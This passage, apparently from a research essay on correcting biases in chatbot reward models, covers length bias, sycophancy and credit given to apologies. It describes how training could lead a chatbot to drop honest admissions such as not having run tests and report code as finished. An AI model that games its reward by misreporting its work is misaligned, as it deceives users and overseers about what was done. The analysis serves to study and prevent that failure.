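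Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They construct four cases with the same original data, reward model and correction, but different starting chatbots. The correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds with a side effect in the second, moves the bias in the third, and removes something useful in the fourth. No score computed from the original data can distinguish the four cases, even if it includes the true quality of every answer.

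They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that its correction had worked in this sense. When they retested one method for removing length bias, the average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across a set of test prompts. Within individual prompts, however, all four leading reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them length affected the score more strongly than it had before the correction.

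They recommend using the corrected reward model and examining the outputs. A developer can do this with best-of-N selection, as Shapira and colleagues did, or with a short period of training. The developer should test at least two different starting chatbots with both the old and the new reward model, and compare the outputs on correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. For apologies, the developer should also count admissions, promises and claims to have checked. This check can find substitution only among the features the developer measures, a limit that Gaebler and colleagues also acknowledge for behaviours missing from their rubric.

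This objection applies less to blinding raters, because blinding changes the labels instead of subtracting a feature from a finished reward. But if blinded raters still reward confident claims, training can lead the model to make more of them once apologies no longer raise its reward.

### The risk to honest admissions

If good service includes consideration and honesty, correcting for apologies could remove some of the behaviour that developers want most. A program that penalizes every answer containing "sorry" will penalize "I'm sorry, I did not run the tests" along with empty apologies. The chatbot could avoid the penalty by leaving out the apology, or by leaving out the whole sentence and reporting that the code is finished. If raters can't tell whether it ran the tests, they may prefer the answer that only says the code is finished.

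Removing the credit for regret can have this effect even without an added penalty, because that credit, though unearned, partly offsets an unfair penalty on honesty. Suppose the admission lowers the score by 0.4 because it is bad news, and the apology raises it by 0.226. If the chatbot admits half of its skipped tests before training and β is 0.1, training will cut that share to 15 percent with the credit for the apology and to 2 percent without it.

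Nobody has tested this with apologies. The closest evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues, who note that penalizing length discourages hedging and that reward models treat the lack of hedging as confidence. Like hedges, admissions warn the user about an answer's weaknesses and take extra words.

Developers can reduce the risk by rewarding accurate admissions directly before they change how they treat regret. For the code report, they can check the chatbot's activity log to see whether it ran the tests, and reward it for reporting this truthfully. The reward for honesty would then not depend on whether raters like the apology. Any later correction should use pairs of answers that make the same admission and differ only in the regret they express, and it should aim to remove the effect of regret rather than penalize it.
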